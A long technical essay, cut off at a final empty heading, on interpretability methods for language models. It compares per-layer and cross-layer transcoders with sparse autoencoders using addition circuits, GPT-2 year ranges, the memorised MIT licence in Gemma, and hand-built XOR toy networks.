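If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The model's own neurons have the same limitation, so the model also needs an intermediate step, though not necessarily the one the CLT uses.

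The researchers tested the paths in Haiku itself by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as though it were adding 9 to 9 while keeping the original tens digit. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact numbers. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate in the model, but weaker evidence for the details of each.

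The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also works outside written sums. In their study of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token should be the publication year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict 45.

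### How much came from covering every sum

A graph for 36 + 59 explains only one answer. To explain two-digit addition more generally, Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid, with one number along each axis. A feature that responds to one of the numbers appears as a stripe, one that responds to the sum as a diagonal line, and one that responds to the last digits as a regular pattern of dots.

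Ameisen and colleagues call these plots "complete descriptions" of the features within this domain because the grid contains every case. On ordinary text, researchers have to guess what a feature means from a sample of passages. Udell could not have used such a grid to label his features, because no grid contains every text in which the next word could be "question".

Keeping only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums also reduced the interference that makes the fixed weights between features hard to read. Most of the remaining connections made sense given the plots. Features for a single number fed lookup features, which fed features for the sum.

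The CLT graph showed the paths for one sum, while the labels and the general account came from covering the whole domain, which does not require a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues adapted their plots from Nikankin and colleagues, who had found similar heuristics in the individual neurons of several models, including Llama. A fair test of Udell's explanation would make the same 10,000 plots for SAE and PLT features in one model and compare the resulting circuits.

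Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their 18-layer model, though the patterns were less clear than in Haiku, so Haiku's ability explains less of the success than one might expect.

### Lookup tables or a helix

Other researchers studied the same 10,000 sums without any sparse features and described the computation differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the residual stream at a number's token across many numbers. One part of the vector grew steadily with the number, while other parts repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as

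h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …),

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C is fitted to the data. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

A model can add numbers in this form by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so the angle gives the last digit. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180, where numbers ending in 5 are. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

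They tested whether the models use the helix by running a sum with the wrong first number and replacing the vector at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. In GPT-J, at the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Using the real vector for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using an approximation built from the same number of directions as the helix, chosen to capture the most variance, raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix directions damaged the model's addition about as much as removing the whole vector. Attention heads in GPT-J move the two helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

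Lindsey and colleagues write in the review by five organisations that transcoders can "shatter" this kind of geometry. A lookup table lists 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 as unrelated entries that happen to have the same last digit, whereas the clock covers both with one rule. If Haiku also adds by rotation, the CLT has turned a short algorithm into a long list of cases, even if every case is right.

But the two accounts may describe different parts of one computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the MLPs combine two helices into a third. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not isolate this step. A single weighted sum with a threshold cannot multiply two quantities, so the network must build the product from simpler pieces, and lookup features could describe those pieces. Ameisen and colleagues see their features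 as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock. They also acknowledge that some roughly periodic features they could not interpret may be artefacts of a periodic representation.

The helix is also an incomplete account. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and waves with these periods do not describe those features. In Llama, the helix for the sum had less effect than in the other two models. For multiplying by 1.5 and for integer division in GPT-J, the helix did worse than directions chosen to capture variance. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study Haiku, so their results do not establish how Haiku adds.

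This is no reason to prefer SAEs to CLTs, since SAE training also rewards accuracy and sparsity and ignores geometry. But it complicates Udell's idea of a global approximation. The clock describes addition more globally than the CLT circuit does, because one formula covers every number, and researchers found it by comparing many inputs rather than by linking layers.

### "Greater than" in GPT-2-small

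Researchers have used both PLTs and CLTs to study how GPT-2-small, the model Udell used, completes year ranges. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", it predicts a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this behaviour to several components, including the MLP in layer 10, where they found neurons that suppress years before the starting date and promote years after it.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced this MLP with a PLT. They ran all 100 prompts with starting years from 1700 to 1799 and picked the features whose activation varied most. Each of the top three responded to starting years in a certain range and promoted the years that followed. An attention head in layer 9 carried information about the starting year to these features from features for two-digit numbers. The fixed weights also linked them to two-digit numbers,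 although these make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

This gives a simple account of the MLP. The researchers tested it by keeping only the most variable features and setting the rest to zero, then doing the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, because that feature promoted all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not quite match the original model.

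The CLT version is messier. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2-small and built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Several of the most influential features promote large numbers, but some of these hardly depend on the starting year. One mainly promotes years above 60, so it would support 62 even if the war began in 1790. Other features are very narrow. One affects the prediction only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11, which makes it look like an entry in a lookup table. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, which is wrong for the task.

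The graph also contains features that earlier work on this behaviour had not reported. One promotes even numbers after odd ones. On ordinary text, it responds before the second half of a contrast, for example at "and" in "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of 5. These features may be part of how GPT-2 predicts years, since people write some numbers more often than others, but they do not explain why the second year should be later than the first.

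The two groups chose their features differently, so we can't conclude from this comparison that PLTs give cleaner circuits. Goodfire chose the features that mattered most for 1711, then examined them on about 100 starting years. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used all 100 years to choose theirs, which favours features that distinguish one year from another. Goodfire thinks combining prompts might have removed some of the distracting features. It also notes that its analysis measures each feature's effect on the output in isolation, although the features may work together.

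In Udell's own model, a per-layer transcoder (PLT) for a single MLP gave a readable account of what that MLP does, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) did not give an obviously better one. This result counts against the idea that crossing layers is what makes circuits explanatory.

Results from other models also suggest that PLTs were good enough to get started. The first public version of the circuit-tracer library used PLTs for Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, and added CLTs later. According to the review by Lindsey and colleagues, several groups reproduced many of the original findings and produced generally sensible graphs, with some gaps and uninterpretable parts. Some of these groups used CLTs, so the replications aren't a clean test of PLTs. The behaviours were also often less interesting because the models were smaller.

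### One licence, two explanations

In at least one case, PLTs and CLTs gave different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT licence, which accompanies a lot of free software, allows people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma 2 2B has memorised this passage and predicts "sell" with almost total certainty. The researchers who built the Boolean toy network mentioned earlier wanted to know whether the model uses its general knowledge of English here or recalls the text.

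The PLT graph contains two important groups of features at the word "or". One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, like "edit" and "build". Together they promote "sell" specifically. The verb-list features receive input from the verbs already in the list and from features for software and legal contexts. The "sell" features receive input from features for "and/or" and for software licences. They also receive input directly from words specific to the MIT licence, which may reflect memorisation. On this account, Gemma uses its ordinary grammar, with a correction from memory.

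The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell", but nothing that corresponds to the grammar features. Another feature is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Most of the input comes from features in the first two layers, which either identify particular words or are active on almost everything. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model looks up the next word from the words before it.

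To test whether the grammar features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active where expected in 11 of the first 20 and in none of the others. When the researchers pushed the features in the negative direction as Gemma completed the MIT licence, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". They also wrote a fictional licence with a similar list of verbs. The same features were active on it, and the same intervention shifted the prediction towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

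These tests show that the features are not specific to the MIT licence and that they affect the form of the verb. The features are in layers 22 and 25, close to the output, so the intervention may work mainly by directly changing the scores of present-tense verbs, which would happen however the model had arrived at "sell". The tests therefore don't show whether the rest of the PLT graph is right, including whether the earlier features, such as those for "and/or", do what the PLT suggests.

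The researchers think the CLT has left out a real step, and they argue that its training encourages such omissions. A reader of their post replied that the example might show only that this particular CLT had missed a feature. The Gemma transcoders the researchers used came from different teams, so the difference may come from how each team trained them rather than from whether features can write to several layers.

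They acknowledge that they do not know how Gemma actually makes this prediction. A model might well use a shallow lookup for memorised text. If Gemma does so here, the CLT is right and the intermediate structure in the PLT is an artifact.

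## Toy models with a known answer

Researchers can build a small network and set its weights by hand to avoid the kind of doubt that remains about the MIT licence. Because they know every step of the computation, they can compare a circuit with the network itself instead of with another substitute. One clear failure in such a network proves that a method can go wrong even when its reconstruction is perfect, but it does not show how often the method goes wrong in a language model.

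### A network that computes XOR in two steps

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Georg Lange and colleagues built a network to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false.

The network has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

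Layer 1 has a single neuron, which reads those four:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

Neuron e is active only if a is true and b is false, and f only if a is false and b is true, so one of them is active exactly when a XOR b is true. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The four inputs and five neurons each have their own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

On the input (1, −1, −1, 1), both XORs are true, and the neurons take these values:

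| Neuron | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| e | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| f | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| g | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| h | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| i | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

If c changes to 1, h drops to 0 and only e is active. The sum in layer 1 is 1 − 1 = 0, and the network outputs false.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and PLTs for comparison. The CLT and the PLTs both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The features in the layer 1 PLT read only from e, f, g and h and were active only when the answer was true, like the real neuron. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features in layer 1 and instead used eight features in layer 0 as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the function true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer.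 The other four corrected the intermediate values when one of the XORs was false.

A single feature can do this by computing the sum a − b − c + d, which is 4 on the input (1, −1, −1, 1) and at most 2 on the other fifteen. With a threshold of 3, the feature is active only on this input, and it can write to e, h and i at once.

A circuit drawn from this CLT would run straight from the inputs to the answer, but an intervention shows that the network doesn't work this way. Suppose we run the network on (1, −1, −1, 1) and set e to 0 after layer 0. The neuron in layer 1 then receives 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the network's answer changes to false. The PLT also changes its answer, because its layer-1 features receive the same four values as on an input where only the second XOR is true. The CLT still answers true, because a feature in layer 0 has already written the answer. The CLT therefore has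 activation match on every possible input but fails at perturbation match.

Ameisen and colleagues hope that a CLT will stay close to the model's own mechanisms because it is trained on a broad range of data and must reproduce the output of every layer, not only the final one. In the XOR network, the training data cover every possible input and the CLT reproduces both layers exactly, but it still gets the mechanism wrong.

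### Why the shortcut costs less

A single layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. A CLT contains such a layer, because its layer-0 features can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. It can therefore represent a deep computation as a shallow one. Shallow networks usually need many more neurons than deep ones, but Lange and colleagues argue that this need not prevent the substitution, because the sparsity penalty applies to active features, and letting an active feature write to more layers adds very little to the penalty.

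The earlier example with four layers extends to any number. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, its joined decoder vector has a length of

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N.

If N separate features each write one of the vectors, their lengths add up to N. For 16 layers, the total is 16, compared with 4 for a single joined feature. The difference is proportionally even larger for each added layer. A feature that writes to nine layers has a joined length of 3, and writing to a tenth raises it by 0.16, whereas a new feature would add 1.

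The tanh in the penalty hardly changes this ratio for weakly active features. For strongly active ones, the penalty is about λ for a single feature, however many layers it writes to, and about Nλ for N features, which favors the shortcut even more. Some CLTs have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features, which doesn't limit extra decoder vectors at all.

The same calculation applies to the XOR network. On the input (1, −1, −1, 1), one feature in layer 0 can write to e, h and i, with a joined length of √3, or about 1.73. Preserving the second step takes two features, one in layer 0 for e and h and one in layer 1 for i, with lengths of √2 and 1, or about 2.41 in total. Both versions reconstruct the outputs perfectly, so training pushes toward the one with the smaller total length, which leaves out the second step.

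### Cross-layer superposition or several steps

A single feature with decoder vectors for several layers is the right description of cross-layer superposition, where those layers work in parallel. A multi-step circuit needs more than one feature, because a later layer transforms what an earlier layer computed. Lange and colleagues point out that a feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look exactly like a shortcut past layers 1 to 9.

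They suggest two ways to tell these cases apart. The simpler is to compare the directions the layers write. An earlier layer has computed a separate intermediate result if the direction it writes is nearly perpendicular to the later layer's. This is true of the XOR network, where e, f, g and h all have different directions from i.

The other test is to cut the connection between the layers in the original network. If the layers work in parallel, the later one doesn't depend on the earlier one's output, and the behaviour should remain. In the XOR network, the answer depends entirely on that connection, so cutting it breaks the network. Removing a neuron isn't enough, because that also removes whatever it contributes in parallel.

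The two tests can disagree. In the earlier example where layer 2 amplifies what layer 1 wrote, the directions are identical, which suggests a single feature, but cutting the connection removes layer 2's contribution, which suggests two steps. Whether a CLT should merge these steps depends on how the circuit will be used. A merged feature is easier to read and loses little for someone who only wants to know where the information came from, but someone who plans to edit layer 2 needs to know that the amplification happens there.

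### A shortcut that is always right

A reader of the post objected that a one-layer CLT might be a good model of this network, since a single MLP layer can compute the whole function. The reader argued that the CLT's different circuit may not matter if it gives the right output on every input. Lange replied that no one-layer CLT can be faithful here, because the real circuit has two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

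The lookup table predicts the answer for every true and false input, but not the effect of setting e to 0. It can also fail on inputs outside the original sixteen. Another reader suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. For the input (1.8, −1, 1, 1), the real network has e = 1.8 + 1 − 1 = 1.8 and the other three neurons in layer 0 are inactive, so i = 0.8. The feature described above would compute 1.8 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2.8, which is below its threshold of 3, so it stays inactive. The matching features for the other three true cases also stay inactive, so a lookup table built from these features would give 0 instead of 0.8. Lange agreed that a faithful substitute should behave like the original on new data and thought the test might also work for real language models.

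### Changing the penalty or the architecture

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be measuring each layer's decoder vector separately and adding up the lengths. A feature that writes to N layers then gets a penalty of about N, the same as N separate features. They had not trained a CLT this way, but Hansen had tried it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. He saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. The lengths of the decoder vectors varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. He suggested adding a separate penalty on those lengths.

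The tanh may partly explain the small effect. The costs for the XOR network on the input (1, −1, −1, 1), with all constants and activations set to 1, are as follows.

| Penalty | One feature in layer 0 | One feature in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Joined length, no tanh | 1.73 | 2.41 |
| Joined length, with tanh | 0.94 | 1.65 |
| Sum of separate lengths, no tanh | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Sum of separate lengths, with tanh | 0.98 | 1.65 |

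Without the tanh, summing the lengths removes the shortcut's advantage. If the sum goes inside the tanh, most of the advantage remains, because the tanh is nearly flat at those values. Applying the tanh to each layer's length before adding would make the penalties equal again, but the loss still wouldn't favour learning the second step over the shortcut. It would also stop rewarding the CLT for merging layers that do work in parallel.

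Hansen's trial is a single data point, and the spread of active features across layers is only an indirect sign of faithfulness. Lange and colleagues found that a CLT for GPT-2-small had far more active features in layer 0 than in later layers, as their argument predicts. But an uneven spread could be correct if some layers do little. They raise the same concern about another possible remedy, a penalty on differences between layers, which could make the CLT learn spurious features where the model computes almost nothing.

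Limiting how far a feature can write, say to the next five layers, would also save a lot of computation. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs a set of decoder vectors for each of 3,240 pairs of layers, and a limit of five would reduce this to about 400. A feature could no longer skip most of the network in one step. However, a limit of five layers, or even one, would not have prevented the error in the XOR network, because the skipped step is in the next layer.

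The last proposal is an auxiliary loss that rewards features for being active when the model's own neurons are. In the XOR network, this would encourage a feature in layer 1 that follows neuron i. But many neurons in a language model are polysemantic, so a feature that follows one closely may be harder to interpret.

### A per-layer transcoder that memorises

Preventing features from writing to several layers does not guarantee faithfulness. In Olah's absolute-value example, the transcoder has no later layers to write to, yet it learns the memorising feature described earlier, which Olah calls a datapoint feature.

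In his basic setup, each entry of the input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers almost exactly the two neurons per entry that the real layer uses, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A datapoint feature appeared once the repeated input, whose first three entries are 1, made up 5% of the training data. The ordinary features for those three entries also rotated so that they were no longer active on the repeated input. For instance, a feature that computes x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ still responds to x₁ when x₂ and x₃ are 0, but gives 0 when all three entries are 1.

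As in the CLT, the incentive is to cover several separate computations with a single feature, because this reduces the total length of the vectors written. Three ordinary features that each write a vector of length 1 have a total length of 3, while one datapoint feature that writes (1, 1, 1) has a length of √3. This transcoder joins different entries of one vector, whereas a CLT joins vectors from different layers.

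Olah scores memorisation by how much a feature writes in the direction of the repeated input, minus the most it writes to any one of the three entries. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. One that writes (1, 0, 0) would score below zero, which Olah counts as 0. He varied how often the input was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was, and found that the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed. Repetition alone is not enough, because without a penalty on active features the transcoder gains nothing from handling the repeated input with a single feature.

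Datapoint features can be correct, because language models memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should have features for those texts. In this toy model, we know that the original layer treats the repeated input like any other, but either the language model or the transcoder could have memorised a text like the MIT licence.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's responses to small changes as well as its outputs. He adds a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians,

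‖J − K‖²,

where J and K are again the derivative tables of the original layer and the transcoder. At the repeated input, the two tables compared earlier differ by 1 in six entries, so the penalty is 6, although the output is exactly right.

Calculating both tables in full would take far too much compute in a large model, so Olah multiplies them by a random vector v and penalises ‖Jv − Kv‖². If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Jv − Kv‖² over random vectors equals the full penalty. Each training step needs only one such vector, and backpropagation computes the products efficiently.

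In the toy model, the penalty eliminated the datapoint feature. The features for the three repeated entries were still slightly rotated, so the recovery was good but not perfect.

A transcoder can also get around a sparsity penalty, much as some image classifiers resist adversarial attacks by distorting their gradients. It can learn features with very large weights and very negative biases, which strongly affect the Jacobian but are barely active. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) at x = 1 has a derivative of 100 but an activation of only 0.01, so a penalty based on activation size is small. The tanh penalty helps because it is closer to counting active features, and Olah suggests also penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

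Olah tested this only on a single layer, but the same idea would detect the CLT's error in the XOR network. On (1, −1, −1, 1), a small increase in any of e, f, g or h raises i by the same amount, so four derivatives of layer 1 equal 1. The CLT has no active features in that layer, so its corresponding derivatives are all 0. However, the penalty would also apply when a CLT correctly merges layers that work in parallel, because the later layer has no features of its own in that case either.

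Some evidence suggests that real transcoders match the Jacobian poorly. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to a small change in at most 50 independent directions, while the MLP it replaces may respond in many more. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the match on Anthropic's 18-layer model and found that it got worse as the transcoders got larger. They propose a replacement in which each active unit applies a matrix to the input instead of writing a fixed vector. It matched the Jacobian substantially better with the same number of active units. But these units have no fixed output direction, so they can't serve as nodes in an ordinary attribution graph and have to label its edges instead.

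Some of the mismatch may be the harmless by-product of superposition that Olah expects. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the match in Gemma 3 4B came mostly from transcoder features that closely copy a single neuron, while the other features matched the MLP poorly.

### A language model with known features

The XOR and absolute-value networks are far simpler than any language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a small language model on children's stories and designed it so that its neurons could serve as the true features. It has five layers, each with 8,192 MLP neurons. At each token, all but the eight most active neurons in each layer are set to zero. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, the kind of sum that SAEs and transcoders are meant to recover.

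This restriction also made the neurons easier to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. The circuits are also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the restricted model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons are enough to keep 95% of that probability, and switching off those eleven leaves about a fifth of it.

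The researchers then trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer's MLP and a transcoder for the same MLP. Each had 8,192 features, with eight active at a time. For each true neuron, they found the learned feature whose output direction was closest to the neuron's and computed the cosine similarity between the two directions.

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the true output directions | 0.465 | 0.709 |
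| Reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |

The SAE recovered the directions less well than the transcoder, even though its task seems easier. It receives the vector it must reproduce, and it is built on the correct assumption that this vector is a sum of a few directions from a set of 8,192. The transcoder probably did better because many different sets of directions can reconstruct the output fairly well, and it also receives the inputs that activate the MLP's directions, which give it extra information about which ones the MLP uses.

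The transcoder still did better when its form no longer exactly matched that of the layer it imitated. The researchers tested this with four or sixteen active features and with two other ways of selecting them, and the result held every time. With four active features, for example, the similarities were 0.661 and 0.378.

This experiment provides one of the comparisons missing from Udell's evidence. It changes what the tool approximates but keeps the tool within a single layer, and the improvement is large. The XOR network provides the other comparison, between PLTs and a CLT, and there the CLT, which crosses layers, did worse. In these small examples, imitating the MLP's function helps, and there is no sign that crossing layers makes a circuit explanatory.

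However, the transcoder's recovery was far from complete. A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees. The directions its features read were further off, with an average similarity of 0.564 to the true ones. Those directions matter just as much for a circuit, because they determine which earlier features have edges into a given feature. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional model would have a similarity of around 0.24.

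### From toys to large models

The XOR network makes memorising unusually easy. There are 16 possible inputs and 32 features per layer, so the CLT could have had a separate feature for every input. A lookup table grows much faster than the real circuit as inputs are added. For ten pairs of inputs, the same design needs 20 neurons in its first layer and one in its second, but a table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features to cover every true case. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts like the one in their example may be impossible with larger inputs, where a CLT might have to learn the intermediate steps.

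That protection is weaker if only a few of the combinations occur. Language data contain many repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations, and a CLT has millions of features available to represent them. Shortcuts should therefore be most common for memorised text. But Lange reports that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the simplest cases for them, and that he and his colleagues could not explain why. The argument for shortcuts predicts only which solutions training will favour among those that reconstruct equally well, and in a large model the CLT may not find any of them.

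The testbed avoids some of these problems because its model learned from real sentences, but the model is still very small. Many of its neurons respond to things like the word "today" at the start of a sentence, mentions of loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues note that a model this small can't represent features that involve abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

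The testbed model also has less superposition than ordinary models, because its designers gave it many neurons and allowed only a few to be active. To study superposition, they trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the layer with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller MLP mixed about 150 of the original ones. The comparison of SAEs and transcoders used the original sparse layer. Repeating it on the smaller MLP would show whether transcoders keep their advantage when the true features are known but no longer correspond to single neurons, which is closer to the situation in GPT-2 or Claude.

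## Scores and training costs of transcoders on language models

Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2 or Claude, so researchers can't check SAEs and transcoders against those features as they did in the testbed. Instead, they compare the tools on scores, such as how well each reconstructs the network's activations at a given sparsity, or how much of an attribution graph its features account for. These comparisons keep the model fixed and change only the tool, unlike Udell's.

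### SAEs and transcoders at equal sparsity

A transcoder has to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, while an SAE reconstructs the output from the output itself, so one might expect a transcoder to need more active features than an SAE to reach the same accuracy.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda found no such penalty. They trained SAEs and transcoders on GPT-2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using several strengths of the sparsity penalty. They replaced one MLP's output with each tool's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted 3.2 million tokens of web text. At equal L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size.

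The comparison may have favored the transcoders. The researchers chose a learning rate by trying several on transcoders, then used it for both tools because they lacked the compute for a second search. They acknowledge that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders if they had used better settings for the SAEs.

They also compared interpretability on one layer of Pythia-410M. For 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features, they read the texts that most activated each feature, without knowing which kind it was. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's to be interpretable, a difference too small to mean much. But among the interpretable features, 16 of the SAE's seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's. This might be because the SAE reconstructed the MLP's input, which still contains the token's own embedding,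 while a transcoder needs to represent the token only if the MLP does something with it.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) made a more recent comparison in *DifFRACT*, using the same design and training set-up for SAEs and transcoders. They studied FLUX.1 [schnell], a transformer that generates images from text and processes the two in separate streams. For each stream, they trained one SAE and one transcoder at each of three depths, all to produce the MLP's output. At equal L0, the transcoders' error was about the same as the SAEs' or slightly lower in all six cases. This is consistent with the older result and the testbed's, although an image generator is very different from GPT-2.

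Transcoders seem to provide fixed edges through the MLP without losing accuracy or sparsity, at least when used one layer at a time, but the resulting circuits may still be incomplete. In the pruned graphs that Mazur and colleagues built, excluding constant terms, other features accounted for 84% of the pre-activation of text features but only 46% for image features. Error nodes accounted for another 30% of the pre-activation of image features.

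### CLTs and PLTs on an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on their 18-layer model, with the same total number of features. When they ran the replacement models without correcting any errors, their largest CLT, with 10 million features, matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts, and the PLTs did worse. The CLT's features also scored higher on two tests in which a language model judged how interpretable they were.

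The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's CLT, even though it has 30 million features and more of them are active per token (about 235, compared with 88). The best-known CLT circuits, including the one for addition, come from the Haiku CLT.

For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues averaged the replacement and completeness scores over 260 short passages. They report that switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the graphs more than any other change in method, with large but diminishing gains from adding features. They also published example graphs, including these:

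| Prompt | Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy about capital cities | Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Patent text | Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Patent text | Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The path length is the average number of edges between a token and the output, with more weight on the paths that have more influence.

On the patent text, the CLT's replacement score is much higher than the PLTs', but its completeness score is only slightly higher. Path length could explain nearly all of this. In a simple chain like the one used earlier to compare the two scores, a completeness of 0.80 gives a replacement score of 0.61 after 2.2 steps, and a completeness of 0.78 gives 0.37 after 4 steps. These lengths are close to the 2.3 and 3.7 that Ameisen and colleagues measured on the other prompt. Real graphs are not simple chains, so this calculation is rough, but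 it suggests that the CLT's features explain each step about as well as the PLTs' do, and that the CLT graph has fewer steps.

Whether fewer steps are an advantage depends on which steps are missing. In the earlier Copenhagen analogy, the CLT's merging removes repetition, but it also hides how the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in the PLT graph.

Both graphs lead from Copenhagen to Denmark, and the difference matters only if someone intervenes. Suppose we suppress the Denmark features halfway through the network. The PLT graph predicts that the later Copenhagen features will also weaken, because the Denmark features were supporting them. The CLT graph doesn't predict this, because it has no later Copenhagen features. If the model does contain this interaction, the CLT's shorter path omits it, and the CLT scores better as a result.

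The method also fails completely on some prompts, which average scores do not show. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. They suspect that the CLT's training data contained too little text of this kind. Safety researchers would particularly want to understand how models respond to such prompts.

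### Why 50% and 98.7% are not comparable

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports a score of 98.7% for a replacement model that uses PLTs. The model replaced is Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest of the four Qwen models the paper studies. The score is much higher than the CLTs' match on 50% of prompts, but the two tests have little in common, so the figures don't show that PLTs are much better than CLTs.

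Ameisen and colleagues took varied passages from a public dataset and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with a confidence below 80%, to exclude tokens that are too easy to be interesting. This makes the test much harder, because a small error can change which token ranks first when the probabilities are close. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 40% and 35%, their logits differ by only ln(0.40/0.35), or about 0.13. If the probabilities are 99% and 0.5%, the difference is about 5.3. An error of 0.2 in the logits could reverse the first ranking but not the second.

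The Qwen test used prompts for three tasks that a chatbot's memory system performs: extracting facts about the user, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from memory. Each prompt ends partway through a fixed output format. In the second task, for example, the model only has to choose between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing. There were 50 prompts for each task and one prediction per prompt, so 98.7% is 148 of 150 predictions. The paper describes this as a share of tokens, which could suggest that the test used running text.

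The paper adds the transcoders' errors back into the replacement model when it builds circuits, but its description of the 98.7% test does not specify whether it also did so there. If it did, the match would be automatic, apart from rounding, and would not be evidence about the transcoders. The paper's KL divergence for Qwen3 0.6B is 0.0004, about 800 times lower than the 0.33 that other researchers measured for a GPT-2 replacement model before they trained it further.

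Ranking PLTs against CLTs requires testing both on the same model with the same prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did this, and the CLT performed better, but they used a private model and a tool they had designed.

### A wider comparison on GPT-2 and Llama

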